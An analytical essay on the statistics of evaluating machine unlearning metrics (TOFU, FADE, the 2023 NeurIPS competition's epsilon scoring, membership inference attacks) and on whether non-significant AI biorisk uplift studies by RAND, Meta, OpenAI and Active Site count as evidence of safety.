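After their experiment with growing shares of the data, Dontsov and colleagues scored each model in CLEAR as 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance between its truth ratios and the retrained model's. The table shows some of their results for LLaVA, an image-and-text model, when it had to forget 20 people. The RMU method pushes the model's internal activations on the forget set towards random values.

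| Model | Retain metric | Forget metric | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.51 | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| Original, before unlearning | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| "I don't know" preference training | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.84 |
| LLMU | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.84 |
| SCRUB | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.85 |
| RMU | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Gradient difference | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.18 |

None of the 11 methods scored higher than the original model, which had unlearned nothing. Five scored 0.84 or 0.85, and the other six scored lower. Preference training brought the forget metric most of the way to the retrained model's level but still scored slightly below the original model. RMU ruined the model, yet it scored only a tenth of a point below the original.

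Part of the problem is that the distances have no reference scale. A second retrained model would score less than 1.00, and the original model's distance is only 0.15. With 20 bins and a forget set of only a few hundred image captions, chance alone could produce a distance of about 0.13. By this measure, the original model may already have been almost as close to the retrained model as a second retrained model would be, which would leave the methods almost no room for improvement.

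A scale would not fix the results for a second model, Qwen2-VL. Its original version scored 0.97, although its forget metric was 0.40 and the retrained model's was 0.05. LLMU raised the score to 0.99, which closes two thirds of the distance, but the forget metric only fell to 0.33. The model still retained most of what it was supposed to forget, but the truth ratios barely reflected this, and a distance between truth ratios can't detect a difference they don't reflect.

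### Comparing what the models would write

*Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* shows how much forget quality depends on the reference answers in an experiment with gradient ascent on Llama 3.1 8B. With two authors to forget, the logarithm of the p-value was −5.03 when calculated with paraphrased answers and −31.05 with the original wording. The drop is clear, but the exact scale of these figures is not, because a base-10 logarithm cannot go below about −22.7 with 40 questions. When asked about one author's parents, the model still recited that the father was a florist and the mother a game developer.

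The paper presents this as a case where forget quality implies success, because the score had improved from −20.73 before unlearning. This reading is too harsh. A log p-value of −5.03 corresponds to a p-value below 0.05 in any usual base, so the test correctly rejected the model, even though the improvement in the score was misleading.

The proposed replacement, *Functional Alignment for Distributional Equivalence* (FADE), needs no reference answers. For each question, the evaluator samples 100 answers from the retrained model and 100 from the unlearned one, then calculates how probable each answer is under both models. FADE is the sum of two averages:

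- over the retrained model's answers, the log of their probability under the retrained model divided by their probability under the unlearned one;
- over the unlearned model's answers, the same with the two models swapped.

Suppose that, when asked about someone's profession, the retrained model answers "dermatologist" 60 percent of the time and "photographer" 40 percent, while the unlearned model gives those answers 30 and 70 percent of the time. The two averages are 0.19 and 0.18, so FADE is about 0.38 nats. FADE is zero for identical models and has no upper limit. Because sampling error can make either average negative, the method takes absolute values before adding them, which biases the result upwards when the models are close. The baseline is the FADE between models retrained with three different seeds.

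On TOFU, none of five unlearning methods got close to that baseline. Two preference-based methods, one of them NPO, often stopped improving while still far above it, and gradient ascent and gradient difference moved further away as training went on. Inverted hinge loss had nearly perfect forget quality and good model utility with 20 authors to forget, but when asked what one author's father did for a living, the model trained with it repeated the word "the". Three retrained models gave the answer "a respected dermatologist in Taipei" probabilities of about 15, 41 and 18 percent, while the closest of the five unlearned models gave it about one in a billion.

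The second experiment used UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark of pictures in many artistic styles. The task was to make the image generator Stable Diffusion forget the styles of Monet, Picasso and Van Gogh, one at a time. The usual score is the share of pictures that a classifier no longer assigns to the forgotten style. FADE estimates probabilities from the model's errors when removing noise from images, because it cannot use exact probabilities for this kind of model. The table shows the results for Monet.

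| Model | Classifier score | FADE |
|---|---|---|
| Second retrained model | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| Original, before unlearning | 0.00 | 84.4 |
| ESD | 1.00 | 180.9 |
| EDiff | 0.99 | 334.7 |
| SalUn | 0.74 | 214.6 |
| SHS | 0.77 | 171.6 |

Every method ended up further from the retrained model than the original was, and the same happened with Picasso and Van Gogh. Asked for a Van Gogh, the retrained models consistently produced a wrong but recognizable style, with browns, blues and wavy backgrounds. ESD and EDiff produced pictures in no particular style, which could reveal to an outsider that someone had removed Van Gogh from the model. (The retrained models had never seen any of the three styles, although each unlearned model had to forget only one, so the comparison is not exact.)

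These results show that the methods don't reproduce retraining, but they don't show that the models retain the material they were meant to forget, because FADE alone cannot distinguish remaining memory from a refusal or from damage. FADE has no upper limit, so an answer that the retrained model would almost never give can account for most of the score. On TOFU, a model treated with one method sometimes replied "My understanding doesn't cover that subject", to which the retrained model assigned an extremely low probability. That reply is a failure if nobody should be able to tell that the data was ever there, but it might satisfy a company that only needs the person's details gone.

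### Testing the metrics

Researchers can check a metric on models whose knowledge they control. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) trained 30 small Llama models that had learned about TOFU's 20 forget-set authors and 30 that had not. Models in the first group learned the facts from questions and answers, paraphrases or biographies. The second group included models trained on false answers about the same authors or on biographies of real celebrities, so a metric could not score well just by detecting the format. Models within each group also differed in learning rate and training length.

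Dorna and colleagues scored a metric's *faithfulness* by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen model with the knowledge gets a higher value than a randomly chosen model without it. A useless metric scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. The truth ratio scored highest of the 12 metrics, at 0.95. They used a version equal to 1/(1 + R), which rises with knowledge and stays between 0 and 1. Several other metrics scored 0.92 or 0.93, and with 30 models per group an AUC of 0.95 has a standard error of about 0.03, so the truth ratio's lead is uncertain.

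They also tested *robustness* on unlearned models in two ways. First, they stored the weights at lower precision, which cannot add knowledge, and marked a metric down if it then showed more knowledge than before. Second, they trained the unlearned models on the forget set again for one pass. If a metric's value rose more than it did for a retrained model given the same training, the metric had probably missed knowledge that was still there. The truth ratio scored only 0.43 on the second test. The best metric overall was *extraction strength*, which measures how little of an answer a model must be given before it can complete the rest word for word.

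Forget quality was not among the 12, although the software includes it. Dorna and colleagues class it as a privacy metric and note that such metrics often need a retrained model or a perfectly matched set of unseen data. That may be why they left it out, though they tested four other privacy metrics. Forget quality also fits this test badly, because a model trained on false answers about the authors lacks the knowledge but may still differ sharply from the retrained model and get a tiny p-value.

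Their ranking of unlearning methods shows why the retrained model matters even for metrics that don't use it. On a forgetting score where higher means less knowledge, the retrained model got 0.31 and gradient difference got 0.97. Gradient difference ranked first on forgetting and utility alone, but last once the ranking also included how closely each model resembled the retrained one under privacy attacks.

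### Measuring knowledge inside the model

A model's answers may hide knowledge that its internal activations still contain. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, took up this problem. *Activation patching* means replacing the activations in one layer of a model with those that another model produced for the same text. They patch the original model, which knows the forgotten facts, and measure how far the log-probability of the key words in the correct answer falls:

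1. They insert the retrained model's activations at each layer. A large fall shows that the layer normally carries knowledge that the retrained model lacks.
2. They insert the unlearned model's activations at the same layers.
3. For each layer, they divide the second fall by the first and limit the result to between 0 and 1.
4. They average these ratios, giving more weight to layers where the first fall was larger.

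The result is the *Unlearning Depth Score*, where 0 means the knowledge is intact and 1 means the unlearned model's activations are as uninformative as the retrained model's. In one example, with the answer "historical fiction", the falls at one layer were 1.299 and 0.299, so the ratio was 0.23, and the score for the whole example was 0.21. A simpler technique that tries to read the answer directly from each layer gave 0.80, apparently because unlearning had changed how the model encoded the fact without removing it.

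Lee and colleagues repeated the OpenUnlearning tests with 20 metrics, using 150 unlearned models to test robustness. They changed the robustness formulas to penalize falls in a metric as well as rises. The overall scores in the table combine faithfulness and robustness.

| Metric | Faithfulness, Dorna and colleagues | Faithfulness, Lee and colleagues | Overall, Dorna and colleagues | Overall, Lee and colleagues |
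|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Exact memorization | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| Unlearning Depth Score | – | 0.97 | – | 0.95 |

The new score came first, though its inventors also chose the revised formulas. It has a built-in scale and works on single questions, so it can show differences between question types. In a model trained to say "I don't know", it averaged 0.62 for yes-or-no questions and less than 0.05 for every other type. Without a retrained model, the second step alone ranks the 150 models almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.994), so the retrained model mainly supplies the scale. Because the score has an upper limit of 1, a model damaged far beyond the retrained one can score the same as a perfect one. The score therefore works only alongside a check on utility.

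*Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 metrics for models that handle images and text. It also left out forget quality, but it included a KS test on truth ratios, which had the highest faithfulness at 0.991, ahead of the Jensen–Shannon distance at 0.934. BLEU, a measure of word overlap, ranked first overall because it was more robust.

This is the best evidence in favour of a KS comparison with a retrained model, but it supports the distance as much as the p-value. An AUC depends only on the order of the scores, and when the number of questions is fixed, D and its p-value rank models the same way. The test also checks only whether a metric can distinguish models that learned the material from models that never did. A metric can do that almost perfectly and still be unreliable for judging which of two nearly successful methods is closer to retraining.

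## Measuring the gap by how well an attacker can tell models apart

A hypothesis test can produce a sound graded score if the evaluator uses its error rates instead of its p-value. Suppose an attacker receives one model and must decide whether it came from unlearning or from retraining. If the unlearning was perfect, the attacker can only guess. The better the attacker can do, the further apart the two kinds of model are. Testing more models makes the estimated error rates more precise but does not push them towards zero as it does a p-value.

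### From error rates to epsilon

Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, build on a definition borrowed from differential privacy. A method achieves *(ε, δ)-unlearning* if, for every set R of possible models,

Pr[retrained model is in R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[unlearned model is in R] + δ,

and the same is true with the two models swapped. In words, no outcome is more than e^ε times as likely under one procedure as under the other, apart from a small allowance δ. The probabilities come from the randomness in training and unlearning. If ε and δ are both zero, nobody can tell the two kinds of model apart. An ε of 0.1, the difference that Ribero and colleagues allowed in one of their tests, permits a ratio of about 1.1, and an ε of 3 permits a ratio of 20.

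The attacker's null hypothesis is that the model is an unlearned one. A false positive is calling an unlearned model retrained, and a false negative is calling a retrained model unlearned. Let R be the set of models that the attacker calls retrained. A retrained model is in R with probability 1 − FNR, where FNR is the false negative rate, and an unlearned model is in R with probability FPR, the false positive rate. Putting these into the definition gives 1 − FNR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ. The same step for the models that the attacker calls unlearned gives a second inequality, and together they are

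FNR + e^ε × FPR ≥ 1 − δ and FPR + e^ε × FNR ≥ 1 − δ.

So if ε and δ are small, no attacker can make both error rates small, however much computing power they have. Turned around, the error rates of any attack show how large ε must be at least:

ε = the larger of ln[(1 − δ − FNR) ÷ FPR] and ln[(1 − δ − FPR) ÷ FNR].

With δ = 0, a false positive rate of 0.2 and a false negative rate of 0.3, the two values are ln(0.7/0.2) = 1.25 and ln(0.8/0.3) = 0.98, so ε is the larger one, about 1.25. An attacker who guesses by tossing a coin has two error rates of 0.5, so ε is zero.

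This score is related to the KS distance, D. If the attacker compares one number per model with a threshold, the smallest possible sum of the two error rates is 1 − D, so rates of 0.2 and 0.3 correspond to a gap of 0.5 between the cumulative curves. But ε is also sensitive to rare giveaways that barely affect D. Suppose an attack recognizes only 5 percent of retrained models, with a false positive rate of 0.1 percent. The gap at that threshold is only 0.049, while ε is ln(0.05/0.001), or 3.9.

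### The 2023 unlearning competition

Triantafillou and colleagues used this idea to score a competition at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. From September to November 2023, 1,121 teams tried to make a classifier forget some of the people in its training data. The classifier predicted a person's age group from a photo of their face. The photos of the people to be forgotten, called the forget set, were about 2 percent of the training photos. Each method had to run in about a fifth of the time retraining takes.

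The organisers scored a method as follows:

1. Run it 512 times with different random seeds, and retrain 512 models without the forget set.
2. Give one forgotten photo to all 1,024 models. For each model, take the probability p of the correct age group and convert it to ln[p/(1 − p)], which spreads out values near 0 and 1.
3. Try many attacks on these numbers. Some use a single threshold. Others use two thresholds and guess by whether the number lies between them, which works better when one kind of model gives more tightly clustered numbers.
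4. Calculate ε for each attack and keep the largest, because the method has to withstand the strongest attack.
5. Convert that ε into points, repeat for every forgotten photo and average the points.

The conversion sorts ε into bins of width 0.5, and a photo in bin n earns 2/2ⁿ points. The score depends on whether the bins are numbered from 0 or 1. Triantafillou and colleagues' formula divides ε by 0.5 and rounds down, which numbers the bins from 0 and would give the best photos 2 points. Their text numbers the bins from 1, as do the official rules in the NeurIPS Unlearning Competition's *Evaluation for the NeurIPS Machine Unlearning Competition* (2023). Under those rules, an ε below 0.5 earns 1 point, from 0.5 to 1 earns 0.5, and from 1 to 1.5 earns 0.25. The example's ε of 1.25 is therefore in bin 3 and earns 0.25 points.

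The organisers call the average *forgetting quality*, but it is unrelated to TOFU's p-value. To get the final score, they multiply it by two ratios. Each ratio is the unlearned models' accuracy divided by the retrained models' accuracy, one measured on the retain set and the other on new photos. Sebastian, the method with the best forgetting quality, reset 99 percent of the network's main weights before training it again, and its score fell more than any other method's when multiplied by these ratios.

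Because the points halve with every bin, the average mostly reflects the photos that a method forgets well. Suppose one method gets an ε of 0.2 on half the photos and 6 on the rest, while another gets 1.2 on all of them. The first method scores higher, 0.50 against 0.25, even though an attacker can identify its unlearned models almost perfectly using half of the photos. The organisers considered using the largest ε instead, but decided against it because many methods are equally bad on their worst photo, so it would hardly separate them. Averaging is sensible for ranking entries, but a person whose photo is in the badly forgotten half would prefer a score based on the largest ε.

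### Which shortcuts kept the ranking

After the competition, Triantafillou and colleagues tested how much of this computation they could save. In their most rigorous design, they estimated each score 20 times, using 1,024 new models of every kind each time. The table shows how many models they need to train from scratch for each design.

| Design | Original models | Retrained models | Ranking of methods |
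|---|---|---|---|
| New models for every estimate | 20,480 | 20,480 | the standard |
| Resampling from a fixed pool | 8,192 | 8,192 | same |
| Same models, unlearning repeated | 1,024 | 1,024 | same |
| One original model, unlearning repeated | 1 | 1,024 | one method scored too low |

The competition had used the last design, with 512 retrained models and one estimate per entry. Fanchuan, the method that did worse under this design, adds no random noise of its own. When it starts from a single original model, it probably produces unlearned models that are too alike to match the variety among retrained ones. Lanyon and colleagues found the same problem when they repeated the unlearning but not the original training. Reusing 1,024 original models solved it with a twentieth of the computation that the most rigorous design needs.

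The *accuracy gap* is the difference between the unlearned and retrained models' accuracy on the forget set. This measure is very common and takes much less compute, but it did not work as a substitute for forgetting quality. Simple fine-tuning did badly on both measures, with an accuracy of 93.6 percent compared with 85.6 percent after retraining, but several methods with similar accuracy gaps had very different forgetting quality. Accuracy counts only whether the top answer is right, so a model that gives someone's correct age group a probability of 99 percent scores the same as one that gives it 60 percent, and an attacker can exploit that difference.

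Several of the leading entries also beat published methods, but the entrants had spent weeks improving this exact score. Triantafillou and colleagues tried to make the comparison fair by also tuning the published methods on the score, but only over a small grid of settings.

### What a limited number of models can show

With 512 models of each kind, the smallest error rate above zero is 1/512. If both rates are that small, ε is ln(511), or about 6.2, which is why the organisers' bins stop at 6.5. The organisers treat an attack with no errors as showing an infinite ε. They discard an attack if exactly one of its error rates is zero, reasoning that a larger sample would probably have contained an error.

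These figures are point estimates that do not account for sampling error. In the example with rates of 0.2 and 0.3, testing 512 models of each kind gives 95 percent confidence intervals with upper ends of about 0.24 and 0.34. Using those upper ends gives an ε of about 1.0 instead of 1.25. Even an attack that makes no errors on 512 models of each kind supports only the claim that ε is at least 4.9.

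Choosing the best threshold on the same models used to measure its error rates biases the estimate upward. Suppose unlearning is perfect, δ is zero and the attacker tries every possible threshold. Unlearned and retrained models then appear in random order among those with the highest values. About 19 percent of the time, some threshold has exactly one retrained model and at least four unlearned ones above it. That ratio of at least 4 to 1 gives an ε of at least 1.39, based on only a handful of models. The same can happen at the low end, so about a third of the photos would get an ε of 1.39 or more by chance. A perfect method would average less than half a point per photo.

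The organisers' own attacks may not have searched so far into the extremes. To check for this problem, Triantafillou and colleagues chose thresholds on one set of 1,024 models of each kind and measured the error rates on another set. Forgetting quality rose slightly, as expected, and the ranking stayed the same. The score is therefore more trustworthy for ranking methods than as an absolute measure of leakage. An evaluator could give the score a reference point by scoring a second batch of retrained models as if they were unlearned.

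In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) found a way to get more evidence from each run. They first tried a standard audit that tells two kinds of model apart. With ten runs, it could not show that ε was above zero even when it made no mistakes. A split of five runs of each kind would explain this, because zero errors in five tries is compatible with a true error rate of up to 52 percent.

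In their own audit of image classifiers, they set aside 4,500 images. Each run trains a model on the retain set and a random half of these images, then unlearns that half. The auditor guesses which of the 4,500 images the model once saw and may skip the 1,500 it is least sure about, so each run supplies 3,000 guesses instead of one. These guesses give a lower bound on ε with 95 percent confidence, and the bound can be far above 6.2.

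A method based on second derivatives of the training error had a lower bound of 142.5. Its mathematical guarantee covers only a class of simpler models that excludes neural networks. Fine-tuning on the retain set and gradient ascent both had bounds of around 80. Model clipping, whose guarantee covers neural networks, had a bound of about zero.

These numbers cannot be compared with the competition's, because they describe removing 2,250 images at once, and a small leak from each can add up to a large total. The methods may also differ less than the results suggest. For model clipping, Sarmasarkar and colleagues used 6 large batches instead of 4,500 single images, because a method that limits the influence of each batch leaves too little trace of a single image to detect. By their formula, the bound from that audit could not have exceeded about 3.2 even if every guess had been right. A result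 near zero is still good on that scale, but it does not confirm a guarantee. In tests on much simpler models, where theory gives a clearer idea of what to expect, a guaranteed ε of 5 produced lower bounds of less than 1.5.

### Weak attackers and stronger ones

Every attack gives only a lower bound on the true ε, so a high value shows that unlearning failed, but a low one may mean that the attack was weak. Many papers have used *membership inference attacks*, which try to work out whether a record was in a model's training data, and have applied one simple rule to all records. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) used a stronger attack called U-LiRA. The attacker trains many practice copies of the model, called *shadow models*. Some unlearn a given record, and others never see it. The attacker then fits a bell curve to each group's confidence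 on that record and checks which curve better fits the real model's confidence.

In one experiment, U-LiRA's accuracy was still above 75 percent at the end of unlearning, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Some records needed more unlearning than others, and those that had already become safe grew vulnerable again as unlearning continued. Using a single stopping point therefore leaves some records insufficiently forgotten and makes others stand out. Hayes and colleagues also warn that an attack tailored to each record is not necessarily the best available.

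Another weakness of using an attack's raw success rate as a score is that the retrained model may not get the best result. Tu, Hu and Ma (2024), in *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*, trace this to biases in the attack. Suppose an attacker labels every blurry photo "never seen", and 30 percent of the forget set and 50 percent of the unseen photos are blurry. The attacker seems to have a 20-point advantage even against a retrained model, which has seen none of the photos in either set. Tu and colleagues average the advantage over all ways of dividing the data, so that every photo is in the forget set as often as in the unseen set. The blurry photos then help the attacker in some divisions and hurt equally in others, so the average advantage against a retrained model is exactly zero. The SWAP test, an approximation that needs less computation, relies on the same symmetry.

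*Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) introduces RULI, another attack that treats each record separately. The attacker trains shadow models, with each target record retained in a third of them, unlearned in a third and held out of training in the rest. The attacker can use these same models to test separately for privacy leakage, where an outsider can recognize that a record was once in the training data, and for poor efficacy, where unlearning has not removed the record's influence. The attacker can also check whether unlearning has exposed records that were supposed to stay in the model.

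RULI focuses on the records most vulnerable to attack, because an average over randomly chosen records can hide serious leaks from a few unusual ones. The drawback of splitting the shadow models three ways is that only a third of them show how a record looks in any one condition.

### The cost for language models

Maini and colleagues said they used questions instead of models as TOFU's sample because training many models is expensive. That expense is no longer prohibitive for small models and small fine-tuning sets. Lanyon and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on TOFU in ten minutes. At that rate, 512 retrained models would take about three and a half days on the same hardware, and the most rigorous of the competition designs would take more than nine months. If the data to forget were part of a large model's original training, every retrained model would have to repeat that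 training, and most evaluators could not train even a handful.

Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that an evaluation requiring far more compute than retraining defeats the purpose of a method meant to save that compute. A developer could evaluate a method thoroughly once, on a small problem, and then rely on it elsewhere, but only if its performance carries over. When the researchers moved the competition entries to a dataset of handwritten characters, with only light tuning, only some still beat the existing methods. None of the settings they tried for Fanchuan worked well.

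## When no significant difference is taken as evidence of safety

When an uplift study serves as a gate, the developer counts a model as safe if people using it do not perform significantly better than people using only the internet. In *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) and *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026), Amazon combines automated tests with human uplift studies to decide whether a model "can be considered safe" with respect to a threshold for weapons risk.

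When a gate relies on a non-significant result, the argument behind it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The study found no significant uplift.
2. If the model gave an uplift large enough to matter, the study would probably have found a significant one.
3. So the model probably gives no uplift large enough to matter.

Developers report that a study found no significant difference, but they often don't say whether it had enough statistical power for that result to be evidence of safety. To show that it did, someone has to state what size of uplift would matter and show that the study was likely to detect it.

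### What a non-significant result is worth

*Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes the same mistake in a medical trial of two treatments for internal bleeding. The trial had only 100 patients, although a sample size calculation had called for 1,800. If the difference that the doctors considered worthwhile had been real, the trial would have had a 5 percent chance of a significant result. The doctors concluded that the treatments were equally effective, but their 95 percent confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

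A non-significant result is evidence against an uplift only if it is more likely without the uplift than with it. At a significance level of 0.05, a test gives a non-significant result 95 percent of the time when there is no uplift, and with probability 1 minus the power when there is an uplift of the stated size. The table gives the ratio of the first probability to the second and shows how far the result should move someone who started with even odds.

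| Power | Ratio | Probability of no uplift, starting from 50 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.0 | 50% |
| 36% | 1.5 | 60% |
| 73% | 3.5 | 78% |
| 90% | 9.5 | 90% |

The bleeding trial belongs in the first row, so its non-significant result was worth nothing as evidence that the treatments were equally good.

Several weak studies can also miss the same real effect. Altman and Bland cite 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks, only five of which found a significant benefit. Together, the trials showed that the drugs cut deaths by 22 percent, but the nonsignificant individual results had delayed acceptance of the drugs for years.

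Altman and Bland add that the burden of proof depends on the question. Doctors can usually reject a new treatment until someone shows that it works. But when something may endanger the public, Altman and Bland doubt that a lack of evidence is a good enough reason to do nothing.

### Three studies from 2024

The first prominent uplift studies tested models that are now long out of date, so they are mainly of historical interest. In January 2024 the research institute RAND published one of them, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, by Mouton, Lucas and Guest. Twelve teams of three people spent up to seven weeks planning a fictional attack. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had one of two language models. Experts scored the plans from 1 to 9. The teams with a model averaged 3.30 and the others 3.52, a difference of −0.22 (p = 0.64). Mouton and colleagues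 concluded that planning such an attack was beyond the models of summer 2023.

The published team scores give a 95 percent interval for the uplift of about −1.25 to +0.80 points, so they don't rule out an uplift of up to 0.8 points. An uplift of that size would raise the average plan to about 4.3, still in the lower half of the scale. This is somewhat reassuring about the average plan, but not about the best plan a team might produce.

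Mouton and colleagues write that their sample could have detected a change of about 1.0 point, but that is roughly the observed difference needed to reach significance. If the true uplift were exactly 1.0, the observed difference would fall short about half the time. The true uplift would have to be about 1.4 points for an 80 percent chance of detection. They also estimate that they would need ten times as many teams to detect a difference of 0.22. Sixteen times is closer, because the test statistic grows with the square root of the sample size and would have to rise from 0.49 to about 1.96.

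*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives readers much less to check. It reports "insignificant uplift" from a cybersecurity study in which 31 experts and 31 novices tried one challenge with only the internet, then a different one with both the internet and Llama 3. Everyone used the model second, so practice, fatigue or a harder second challenge could have hidden an effect or created the appearance of one.

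For chemical and biological weapons, Meta compared teams of two with and without Llama 3, found no significant uplift, and assessed the risk of releasing the models as low. The paper gives no group sizes, effect, interval or p-value for this study, so readers cannot work out how large an uplift the data could not rule out. It reports that a power analysis showed the sample was sufficient, but does not give the size of uplift the analysis assumed. Meta also found no significant uplift when it analyzed each model and each type of weapon separately, but those comparisons had fewer teams, which made non-significant results even more likely.

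The third study, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), had 100 participants, half of them biology experts and half students. Half of each group had GPT-4. On a 10-point accuracy scale, those with GPT-4 averaged 0.88 points higher among experts and 0.25 points higher among students. OpenAI found neither difference significant and described the uplift as "at most" mild.

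A claim of "at most" needs an upper limit as well as an average. That limit can be estimated from a footnote in which OpenAI says the difference in total accuracy would have been significant without a correction for multiple tests. If the footnote refers to the experts, the standard error was no more than about 0.52, and the upper end of a 95 percent interval was no more than about 1.9 points.

OpenAI interpreted its result more cautiously than most readers did. It warned that the study could detect only very large effects, and it took the results as a sign that GPT-4 may help experts find dangerous information. It also noted that statistical methods mostly guard against false positives, although a false negative could do much more harm in a test of model risk.

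*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review, states that every study with an internet-only comparison found a non-significant increase in risk. In fact, Mouton and colleagues found a small decrease. Even if every study had found an increase, that would offer little reassurance, because a series of small increases can add up to good evidence of an effect, as the results of the heart attack trials did.

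### The dispute over OpenAI's correction

OpenAI ran a separate test for each combination of five measures, five tasks and two groups of participants, which makes 50 tests. It then applied a *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 50 tests, 0.05 becomes 0.001.

In 2024, Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, called the correction for multiple comparisons in OpenAI's GPT-4 study needless and inappropriate. Researchers use this correction to guard against someone trying many comparisons and reporting whichever one looks interesting. OpenAI's study had one obvious question from the start, which was whether the model makes people more accurate. Marcus also noted that the experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, which would happen 1 time in 32 if each task were a coin toss.

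The coin-toss argument is weak because the same 50 experts did all five tasks. If the more able experts happened to be assigned to the GPT-4 group, all five results would tend to favor that group. Marcus also cites the 4 of 25 experts with GPT-4 who reached a high score on one task, compared with 1 of 25 without it. If GPT-4 made no difference, at least four of the five high scorers would still be in the GPT-4 group by chance about one time in six.

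OpenAI had a reason to correct for multiple tests, though the main objection is stronger. If a model had no effect, 50 independent tests at the 0.05 level would produce at least one false alarm 92 percent of the time. Choosing total accuracy after seeing the data would also raise the risk of a false alarm, because it would be picked from many outcomes.

The correction prevents false alarms by allowing more misses. Suppose GPT-4 raised experts' scores by 0.8 standard deviations, which most researchers would call a large effect. With 25 people in each group, a one-sided test would detect it 87 percent of the time at the 0.05 level but only about a third of the time at 0.001. A developer might respond to a false alarm by running another study or adding unnecessary safeguards, but after a miss it might release a dangerous model.

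Researchers can avoid most of this conflict by naming one main outcome before they collect data. That outcome then needs no correction for multiple comparisons, and they can't have picked it for its result. Marcus called for a follow-up of this kind, with more experts.

### The Active Site trial

The largest uplift trial in a physical laboratory did name its main outcome in advance, although its participants were novices. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which the research organisation Active Site ran in Massachusetts from June to August 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. The control group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the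 safety classifiers switched off. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five laboratory tasks without human guidance, and the assessors did not know who had used AI.

The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The one-sided p-value is 0.759, above 0.5 because the AI group did slightly worse. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI reducing the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. A standard method for small counts gives an upper limit of about 7 percentage points on the increase.

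Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8 percent of the control group and 40.4 percent of the AI group would finish, and about 75 people per group would have given them 90 percent power to detect that difference. Far fewer people finished, so the power was only about 36 percent for a doubling of the odds of success and 73 percent for a tripling. With five successes in the control group, the AI group needed 13 for a significant result, a rate more than two and a half times as high. At such low success rates, a study would need about 440 people per group to have 90 percent power to detect a doubling of the odds.

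Other outcomes look less reassuring. On the core task that most people completed, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the control group (p = 0.059). The interval for this difference runs from about −2 to +29 percentage points. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7 and 62.5 percent (p = 0.025). A gate with a 0.05 threshold would therefore pass the models using all participants but fail them using only regular attenders. If the researchers had corrected for the four individual tasks they tested this way, the threshold would have been 0.0125 and the models would have passed in both analyses.

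The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked within the tasks. After seeing the results, they combined all five tasks in one Bayesian model, which uses stated assumptions and the data to calculate how probable each size of effect is. They estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability that AI helps at all is about 86 percent. A reader told only that the main result was "not significant" would not learn that the trial's own analysis found some uplift more likely than not.

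The range covers the uncertainty from the limited number of people and tasks, but not the difference between the trial and real misuse. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse, and the participants had only four hours of training in using AI. More skilled or persistent users might gain more. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate, partly because models and the tools built around them keep improving.

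### Uplift on computer tasks and in newer models

Some recent studies have found clear uplift. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices with and without language models on computer-based biology problems. Access to the models multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87), and accuracy rose from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. With a 5 percent baseline, the interval corresponds to an accuracy with AI of about 12 to 27 percent.

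That is more than a threefold increase in the success rate, which is outside the interval for the main outcome of the Active Site trial. Low power alone is therefore unlikely to explain why one study found a large effect and the other did not. The models of that period probably helped novices more with questions on a screen than with laboratory work.

Developers' own trials have also stopped producing null results. *RSP Evaluations* is a set of notes on Anthropic's system card, or public report on abilities and risks, for its model Claude Mythos Preview. It describes a virology trial in which participants scored an average of 0.27 without AI and 0.68 with the model working as an agent. Those helped by Mythos Preview also made fewer critical errors than those helped by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaging 4.3 compared with 6.6.

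Once a trial shows an uplift, the developer has to decide whether it is large enough to matter, which a significance test cannot determine. One option is to accept that the model may be dangerous and restrict what it will do. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 1, 2026) describes two forms of the same model. Fable, the form for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. A developer who takes this approach relies more on showing that the safeguards work than on showing that the model gives no uplift.

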